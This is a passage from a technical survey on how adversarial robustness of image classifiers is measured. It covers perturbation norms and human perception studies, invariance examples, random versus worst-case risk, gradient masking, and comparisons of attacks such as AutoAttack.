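The distance between classes in a dataset limits which larger budgets are worth measuring. Risse and colleagues computed the distance from images to the nearest image of another class. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.27 in ℓ∞ and 3.61 in ℓ2, and they argue that any classifier must give up some accuracy for robustness beyond this point. Strictly, the conflict begins at half the distance, because the midpoint between the two images is then within the budget of both and can have only one label. Half the distance is about 34 brightness levels in ℓ∞ and 1.8 in ℓ2, so robustness is still possible in principle well above the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. The range is much narrower for German traffic signs, whose smallest ℓ∞ distance is 0.07, half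 of which is about nine brightness levels.

If one model's curve is above another's at every budget, these choices don't matter, because accuracy at any budget, mean length and mean square all rank that model higher. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 passes is already entirely below C6's after 12,000. Further search could only lower it, so an evaluator can reject C9 after a third of the passes.

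Scionis and colleagues caution that when the curves cross, an area does not show whether a defence is strong against small or large perturbations. They advise choosing by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use. Someone who expects attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 should therefore prefer C19 to C8, even though C8 has a much higher index.

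## Whether pixel distance and worst-case search measure the right thing

Accuracy at one budget, average distance and the full curve all assume that a small norm means a small change to the picture, and that the nearest error is enough to judge the model by. Critics reject one assumption or the other. If the first is wrong, a model can score well by keeping the same prediction after changes that any person would notice. If the second is wrong, one rare error near an input can lower a model's score as much as thousands would.

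### Equal mean squares, different pictures

Raising the red value of one black pixel in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 puts a bright red dot on the picture. Changing all 3,072 features by 0.018, less than five brightness levels, gives the same mean squared perturbation but adds only a faint grain or tint.

Two perturbations of the same ℓ2 size can also differ in whether they change what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19. They describe random noise of the same size as imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and change its answer for the pineapple, but it counts as robust at an ℓ2 budget of 19 only if it answers "goldfinch" for both.

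Norms also assign large values to some changes that people hardly notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotations and shifts as examples. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two such changes to CIFAR-10 images, which made a network classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Each changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 features and had an ℓ2 length of at least 15.8. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, so the squared length is about 1,000 times the maximum it allows.

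### Human judgements of similarity

Sharif and colleagues ask whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. The rotated images show that it is not necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. For each norm, one group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

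| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels in each. People weren't hesitating over blurred shapes: their average confidence in these wrong answers was 4.19 out of 5. For CIFAR-10, a program held the norm fixed and pushed the image towards low structural similarity with the original. (Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a standard measure of image quality.)

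The MNIST result is the strongest of the three because earlier attacks had changed a similar share of pixels. The CIFAR-10 changes are far larger than today's budgets. An ℓ2 length of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5 and exceeds the distance between the closest two CIFAR-10 images of different classes, which is 3.61. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds. Their study therefore shows that the norms fail at large budgets, but not how badly they fail at 8/255.

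Other experiments had people judge similarity directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 altered versions. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the ℓ1 ranking. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images in a public database and used them to test fifteen possible substitutes for the norms.

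*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) looked for the point at which people just notice a difference. None of the distances it tested, including SSIM and distances between a network's internal features, matched that point well. The closest was the 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes. It does at least separate the two perturbations at the start of this section, giving 1 for the red dot and 0.26 for the faint grain.

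### Learned distances and their weaknesses

SSIM, a possible replacement for the norms, can rate similarity too low or too high. The rotated horse scores only 0.36 out of 1 against its original, although the two look alike. Sharif and colleagues also swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the same photograph with added noise.

A more successful candidate is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features a neural network computes from each of the two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested it on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, it had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception of the altered images.

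But LPIPS is a neural network, and attackers can fool it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) moves an image towards a quite different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. People can clearly see the difference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) studies the reverse case, where changes that people cannot see overturn the metric's judgement. A correlation measured on ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence about attacks that also target the metric.

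Tramèr and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. A distance is aligned if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. With an aligned distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

### When the picture changes but the label stays

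Accuracy under attack counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 within the budget, a model that answers "5" is therefore marked wrong, while one that still answers "3" is marked right. Mean squared perturbation has the same fault. Suppose the digit becomes a 5 at an ℓ2 distance of 2. A model that answers "5" at that point has a squared distance of at most 4 on that input, while one that keeps answering "3" up to a distance of 3 scores 9 and so counts as more robust.

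Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples, because the picture changes and the model's answer does not. They made them for MNIST without using any model:

1. For each digit, the program takes training images of other digits and tries small rotations and shifts of each.
2. It picks the transformed image that is closest to the original under the chosen norm.
3. For ℓ∞, it moves the original towards that image as far as the budget allows. For ℓ0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies over only some of the clusters.

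They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Share of images with a new digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic (about 26 pixels) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

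These figures limit how robust an MNIST classifier should be. At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the images became new digits, and a classifier that always answered as people do would be marked wrong on them. Its robust accuracy could therefore be at most about 79%, with a margin of 8 points for the sample of 100. Croce and Hein tested a model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at that budget, so some of its certified answers must be wrong by human judgement.

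Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even on pictures that people would now label differently.

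Undefended networks did better on these images than defended ones. On the successful ℓ0 examples, an undefended network matched the human label 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples. On the successful ℓ∞ examples at 0.3, the same networks matched it 33% and 0% of the time. The samples are small, but every defended network tested did worse than the undefended one, and training against larger perturbations lowered agreement with human labels further. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, though networks trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

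This is unusually easy to show on MNIST, where the perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues had fewer examples from other datasets. They cite a perturbation of 16/255 that can make an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, and CIFAR-10 defences trained against perturbations of 32/255, which are large enough for an attacker to blend one class into another.

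### A human ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack at this budget on their best network, which leads the RobustBench ranking with 74% accuracy, and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that people would score about 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. For instance, people disagreed with the label "horse" for one attacked image of a horse.

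If the estimate is right, the leading model is 16 points below human performance, though it is 26 points below a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the results and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best model.

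The 90% limit is approximate. Participants in Sharif's study mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so some human errors on attacked images would occur without any attack. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and it changes what people see in an image only by accident. An attacker who deliberately changed the content within 8/255 might make more than a tenth of the labels wrong.

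### Limiting the attacker to a point's own neighbourhood

One remedy is to require the altered input to stay closer to the original than to any other data point. Kim, Parviainen and Malde, in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, propose an attacker who must keep the altered input inside this region, called the original's Voronoi cell, and within ε of the original.

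In a dataset with one cat at position 0 on a line and one dog at position 1, a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 gets both right. An ordinary attacker with a budget of 0.6 can push each point across the boundary, so accuracy under attack is 0%. A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 50%, which makes it look more robust. Under the Voronoi limit, neither point can move past 0.5, so the first classifier scores 100%.

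Kim has called a score of this kind "genuine adversarial accuracy". It does not force a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Kim and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour classifier is the most robust one possible against their attacker on the training data. That result also shows that the method is limited by pixel distance, which determines both the cells and the budget. If someone edits a 3 into a 5, the new image may still be closer to the original 3 than to any other image in the dataset. The attacker could then use it, and the score would count only "3" as correct.

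### Attackers who need not make small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to small norms for a more practical reason: they could not find a convincing case of a real attacker who had to keep a change imperceptible. They describe what attackers do instead:

- People who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Their viewers don't mind.
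- Spammers build an image from nothing, with no original to stay close to.
- Malware authors may rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

In each case the attacker has to preserve something other than closeness in pixels, such as the content of the video or the function of the program. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by attacking the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed the background freely but left every bright pixel and its close surroundings alone. The digits remained easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a randomly placed line across the digit and typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

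They also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. The RobustBench leader misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 0.5%, which raises the average to about 200 attempts.

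### Counting changed words in text

Squared distance has no direct counterpart in text, because the change from "good" to "fine" can't be measured in brightness levels. Toolkits for attacking text classifiers therefore report accuracy under attack alongside the average share of words changed. This share is an ℓ0 count divided by the length of the text, so it serves the same purpose as mean squared perturbation per feature does for images.

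It has the same weakness as the pixel norms, in a form that is easier to see. Consider a review that reads "The acting was not good":

| Altered review | Words changed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The acting was very good | 1 of 5 (20%) | reversed |
| The performances were not great | 3 of 5 (60%) | about the same |

A sentiment classifier should change its answer on the first and keep it on the second, even though the first has the smaller perturbation. Dividing by length complicates this further, because one changed word is 20% of this review but 0.5% of a 200-word review. Attacks on text often also check that the change preserves the meaning, for example by requiring a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences according to a language model. Like LPIPS, this check relies on a model that can be wrong.

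Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a better-motivated limit on the attacker. Spammers used to misspell the words that filters checked for, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter to withstand this. The spammer can misspell any number of words as long as readers can still understand the message.

### How many perturbations cause an error?

The second group of critics accepts the norm but questions the search for a single worst point. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input. A strong attack finds the remaining 1%, so accuracy under attack is 0%, the same as with no defence.

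Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how hard errors are to find from a random starting direction. For ℓ2, the procedure is as follows:

1. The evaluator draws a random direction and considers the perturbation of length ε in that direction.
2. An attack searches for an error among perturbations of the same length that lie within some angle α of it.
3. A binary search finds the smallest α at which the attack succeeds.
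4. The evaluator repeats this for 100 directions and averages the angles.

A larger average angle means errors are rarer or further apart. For ℓ∞, the evaluator starts from a random perturbation that moves every feature up or down by the full ε, then counts how many randomly chosen features the attack must control to cause an error.

The angle partly repeats the information in the distance. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary, so if the boundary lies at distance d, the attacker has to turn by an angle whose sine is d/ε. At ε = 0.5, an error at distance 0.1 gives an angle of 0.20 radians, and one at 0.3 gives 0.64. Sparsity adds information only where the boundary is not flat, for example where the errors occupy small pockets.

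Olivier and Raj compared versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three of the defences in the table process the image before classifying it, and earlier researchers had broken all three. RICAP trains the network on images pieced together from parts of several others.

| Version | Accuracy under attack | Features the attack must control |
|---|---|---|
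| Ordinary training | 0% | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 81 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0% | 78 |
| Smoothing and feature squeezing | 0% | 87 |
| RICAP | 0% | 105 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 47% | 277 |

The first five rows can be distinguished by sparsity but not by accuracy. Olivier and Raj conclude that some "broken" defences do remove part of the harmful perturbations. But this depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, no preprocessing defence raised the angle above the ordinary network's 0.180 radians, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.161.

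Comparisons between strong models are harder to interpret because the average covers only inputs on which the attack succeeds. A much larger network with 66% accuracy under attack scored 202, below the 277 of the ResNet-18 with 47%. The larger network could score lower without having more errors around any input. Suppose a model has two vulnerable inputs, with values of 200 and 300, for an average of 250. If an improved model raises the first to 210 and makes the second fully robust, only the first still counts, so the average falls to 210 although both inputs are safer. Olivier and Raj say that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for ranking strong defences.

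### Random perturbations instead of chosen ones

Probabilistic robustness removes the attacker altogether. Robey and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a requirement that a model be right on most perturbations of a given size, drawn at random, instead of on all of them. For one input, the risk is

risk = Pr[f(x + η) ≠ y]

where η is a random perturbation of fixed length. An input passes if its risk is below some small threshold. According to Olivier and Raj, the results of Robey and colleagues show hardly any correlation between this kind of robustness and the adversarial kind.

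In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tried up to 700,000 random ℓ∞ perturbations per image on a ResNet-50 and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. The error rate was still far below that of ordinary attacks with the same budget, except at large budgets, where it came close.

In high dimensions, errors can be both rare under random noise and close to the input. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and random noise with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 crosses it once in a million draws on CIFAR-10. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions, so a typical draw moves the input only about 0.009 towards the boundary. A one-in-a-million draw moves it about 4.75 times as far, so the boundary is about 0.043 away. An attacker who knows the direction can cross it with a perturbation less than a tenth as long as the noise.

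Rossolini connects the two kinds of risk with a scale between them. He takes the direction v that an attack has found, adds κ times v to random noise, and rescales the sum to the length of the attack's perturbation. With κ = 0 this is pure noise, and with a very large κ it is the attack itself. The share of such perturbations that cause an error is the directional perturbation risk. As a reference point he uses κ = n^(1/4), about 19 for ImageNet images. These results are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 2,000 images:

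| Attack | ResNet-50: success rate | ResNet-50: risk at reference | ViT-B: success rate | ViT-B: risk at reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 70.1% | 8.1% |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 87.8% | 8.2% |

The attack with the highest success rate finds the narrowest regions of error, and these errors disappear when most of the perturbation is noise. The single-step attack fails more often but tends to find broader regions of error. An attack's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how accurate a model will be under random disturbances of the same size.

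Geometry helps explain the low risks. At the reference point, the noise is about 20 times as long as the push towards the error, so a typical perturbation is about 87 degrees away from the attack's direction. With a flat boundary and an ℓ2 attack aimed straight at it, an error would normally occur only if the distance from the image to the boundary were less than about 5% of the perturbation's length. For most of the vulnerable images, the boundary would be farther away than that.

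Whether random or worst-case risk matters more depends on where the perturbations come from. Random risk better describes a faulty sensor, because its errors aren't chosen to fool the model. An attacker who can compute gradients searches for the worst direction, so worst-case risk matters even if only one perturbation in a million would work.

### Small norms as a necessary test

Defenders of the norms can accept most of this criticism and still keep the test. If the budget is small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can also make every change within the budget. A model's robust accuracy against this broader attacker therefore cannot be higher than its robust accuracy within the budget.

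Limiting perturbations to a small norm also lets the evaluator reuse the original label. If every image close to a picture of a horse also shows a horse, a program can generate and grade thousands of new test images without anyone looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced the fast gradient sign method intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

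So far, networks trained to resist small-norm attacks have mostly not withstood other kinds of change. The MNIST network that withstood changes of 0.3 classified no images correctly once the background changed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against ℓ∞ attacks still fail under small rotations and shifts, and argues that no single, simply defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough. Passing the small-norm test is therefore only weak evidence that a network is secure in general, although failing it strongly suggests that the network is vulnerable.

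Passing also has a price, because defended models make more errors when nobody attacks. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, dissents from part of its argument and suggests weighing that price against how often an attacker is present. Without an attack, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.82 points ahead of the RobustBench leader. Under attack, undefended networks get about 0% right and the leader 73.71%. If a share p of inputs come from an attacker with a budget of 8/255, the two models are equally accurate when

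5.82 · (1 − p) = 73.71 · p

which gives p ≈ 7.3%. A 2018 comparison that Goodfellow cites, between an undefended network and a different defence, put the break-even point at 7.1%. Only attackers who use small perturbations count towards this share. If the attackers prefer to crop, rotate or redraw the image, the operator needs to know the two models' accuracy under those changes instead.

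## How far each number depends on the attack

The leader's 73.71% in that calculation is an upper bound. A mean squared perturbation calculated from an attack's distances is also an upper bound, unless the evaluator leaves out the inputs on which the attack failed. A weak attack overstates the model's robustness on both measures, but by different amounts.

Suppose an attack always finds an error, but at c times the true minimal distance. Then

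measured accuracy at ε = robust accuracy at ε/c

measured mean squared perturbation = c² × true value

If the attack doubles every distance, models A and B from the invented example score as follows:

| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy at 1 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean squared perturbation | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.828 | 7.312 |

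The mean square quadruples for both models. The error in accuracy ranges from 0 to 100 percentage points, depending on how many inputs have their nearest misclassified point at a distance between half the budget and the full budget.

Real attacks do well on some inputs and badly on others. Suppose an attack finds the exact distance for every input to model B except input 4, where it returns 0.6 instead of 0.3. Accuracy at 0.5 doubles from 20% to 40%, but mean squared perturbation rises only from 1.828 to 1.882. If the attack's only error is instead on input 5, where it returns 3.6 and the true distance is 3.0, accuracy at 0.5 doesn't change and mean squared perturbation rises to 2.62. Accuracy is therefore sensitive to attack failures near the budget, while mean squared perturbation is sensitive to failures on the inputs that are hardest to break.

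### One network, several scores

Brendel and colleagues ran four attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks. These are their median squared distances per feature for two of the networks, in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 10 | 10 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | 1.9 | 0.75 |

The sign attack gives both networks the same score. Under the other three attacks, VGG-19's score is between 2.5 and 2.9 times ResNet-50's, but each network's score varies by a factor of three across those attacks. Someone who tested VGG-19 with DeepFool and took ResNet-50's score from a paper that used the Carlini–Wagner attack would compare 1.9 for VGG-19 with 2.2 for ResNet-50 and rank the two networks in the wrong order.

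Accuracy at a standard budget would hardly show these differences. On 224 × 224 pixel images, all eight scores correspond to ℓ2 lengths below 0.4. Evaluators commonly use an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet, and at that budget all four attacks would succeed on most of the images.

Accuracy can vary much more from one attack to another on a network that resists attack. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used ℓ2 perturbations to test an MNIST network trained with ℓ∞ adversarial examples. In the table, PGD is projected gradient descent, and each run starts from a new random point. The last four attacks do not use the network's gradients.

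| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.0, the network's robust accuracy is at most 16.7%. The network does have 79.6% accuracy under one run of PGD, but that figure describes the network and the attack together. Accuracy can also vary by chance between runs of the same attack. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the Square Attack ten times on 1,000 images, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

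The attacks give much closer results under ℓ∞, the norm used to train the network. At a budget of 0.3, the best gradient attacks known at the time left 88.13% of the images correctly classified, and the Square Attack left 88.25%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. These results suggest that the sensitivity varies greatly between tests.

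Some models hinder an attack more than others do, so the attack can overestimate their robustness by different factors. Comparisons are sound only if the factor is about the same for every model. Suppose an attack finds the exact distances for model B but returns distances 2.3 times too long for model A. Model A's mean squared perturbation rises from 0.36 to 1.90, and A overtakes B.

### Gradient masking

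The most common reason for such a difference is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding nearby errors. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how this can happen. It replaces each feature with a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 has the same code. A tiny change to a feature therefore usually leaves its code unchanged, and the gradient is zero. But lowering a feature from 0.62 to 0.6 changes its code, which can change the model's answer.

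An older defence, defensive distillation, masks gradients by making the network's scores very large. It works in three steps.

1. The developer trains a network that divides its scores by a number T, the temperature, before it converts them into probabilities.
2. A second network with the same architecture learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T.
3. In use, the second network runs with T set to 1.

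The second network has learned scores large enough to give confident predictions even after division by T. Without the division, the scores are about T times larger, and the probability of the top class rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, as in the earlier example where all the scores were multiplied by 100.

According to Brendel and colleagues, distillation at first cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When attackers ran the same attacks on the raw scores instead of the probabilities, the success rate returned to almost 100%.

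Brendel and colleagues repeated the test with distances, using the Boundary Attack, which relies only on the model's final label. The scores are again median squared distances per feature.

| Network | Fast gradient sign | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack, as ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, distilled | fails | 0.0042 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.000025 | 0.0000056 | 0.13 |
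| CIFAR-10, distilled | fails | 0.000013 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who used only the sign attack and followed Foolbox's rule of recording failures as infinite would report that both distilled networks were infinitely robust. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation does not make networks significantly more robust. The MNIST result supports this well, since the perturbation length rises by only 8%. On CIFAR-10 the squared distance more than doubles and the length grows by half, so distillation may have helped a little, or the Boundary Attack may have searched less well on the distilled network. Even so, the length is only 0.20, far below the usual budget of 0.5.

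The Boundary Attack takes a lot of computation. On ResNet-50 it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, and none offered a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the papers had set.

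Athalye and colleagues found three causes, each with its own remedy. Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as thermometer encoding. The attacker computes the model's output as usual but replaces that step with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. If a defence only cleans up the image slightly, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing. They call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

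Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker then averages the gradient over many draws. The last kind of defence runs a network many times before producing an output, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow without limit. In that case, the attacker can use BPDA again or search over different variables.

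The table compares accuracy under the attacks that the developers used with accuracy under the new ones.

| Defence | Source of the masking | Developers' attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Stepwise codes | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Stepwise codes | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Steps without gradients, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
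| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | Repeated network runs | 46% | 9% |

Masking can reverse a ranking, as it did for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone had 47% accuracy at the same budget. Adding the encoding appeared to raise accuracy by 33 points, but under the new attack it lowered accuracy by 17 points. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model with the encoding was trained against a comparatively weak attack and so was not robust to a stronger one.

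The developers of random resizing had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient made it practical. A random defence may misclassify an image once by bad luck, so Athalye and colleagues also used a strict rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy with random resizing still fell to 0%. Under the same rule, accuracy with stochastic activation pruning, another random defence, fell below 10%. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step.

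Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator, was the defence that survived in part. The new attack succeeded on 45% of the images. Athalye and colleagues attribute its failure on the other 55% to the defence's imprecise search for a matching digit rather than to its design. They could find misclassified digits that the generator itself produces, and a perfect search would leave those unchanged.

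The two defences that did not rely on masking were adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either.

### Masking after 2018

Andriushchenko and colleagues found another case in post-averaging, a defence that averages a network's outputs over random points on several spheres around the input. Its developers had measured its accuracy with PGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the Square Attack gave very different results:

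| Dataset | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.4% |

If 88.4% had been correct, post-averaging would be nearly 15 points ahead of the current RobustBench leader. On ImageNet, PGD missed errors on about three-quarters of all images.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked small networks trained on voting data and got zero gradients from two of them. The networks were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, which the paper attributes to the software's limited numerical precision. An attack with a modified logit-ratio loss overcame the zero gradients. The usual targeted form of that loss needs scores for four classes, so it would not have worked on these networks, which had only two.

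*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as an unsolved problem. One of its examples is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that can mask gradients under some training settings and so appear more robust than it is. Another is purification, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In that case the error was in the tests, which calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly.

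Some defences that hinder gradient attacks do make a model more robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA with suitable substitutes. Another, a high-realism version of CRDR, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Attacks that used its true gradients were the most effective or close to it, as expected of a model without gradient masking. At the larger budget of 16/255, however, substitute gradients sometimes worked better.

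### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

In 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested how much AutoAttack still misses. They chose ensembles of minimum-norm attacks using 17 of their 30 defended models, then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13. The results below are for their largest ensembles.

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or lowered AutoAttack's accuracy | Average difference |
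|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | ensemble lower by 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | ensemble lower by 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack lower by 0.2 points |

The ℓ2 average conceals large differences between datasets. On the eight CIFAR-10 models, the ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and never by more than 1.5. On three of the five ImageNet models, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points or more:

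| ImageNet model, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 20.3% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| I9 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| I10 | 31.4% | 28.9% | 27.5% |

For I3, nearly a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack were not robust. Sampling error cannot explain this, because both attacks used the same images and every additional error an attack finds is real. Computing time may explain some of the difference, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it succeeds and used only 2,204 forward and backward passes on I3.

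AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores seem reliable for models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, which is the usual case in RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking, and less so for other models. On the study's four ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models, all among the 17 used to choose the ensembles, AutoAttack and the ensemble differ by at most 0.1 points under ℓ2. All ten ImageNet models in the study and seven of the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models were instead trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. So was the MNIST network whose robustness to ℓ2 attacks PGD badly overestimated.

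Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's largest lead over the ensemble is 0.9 points, on the ImageNet model I6.

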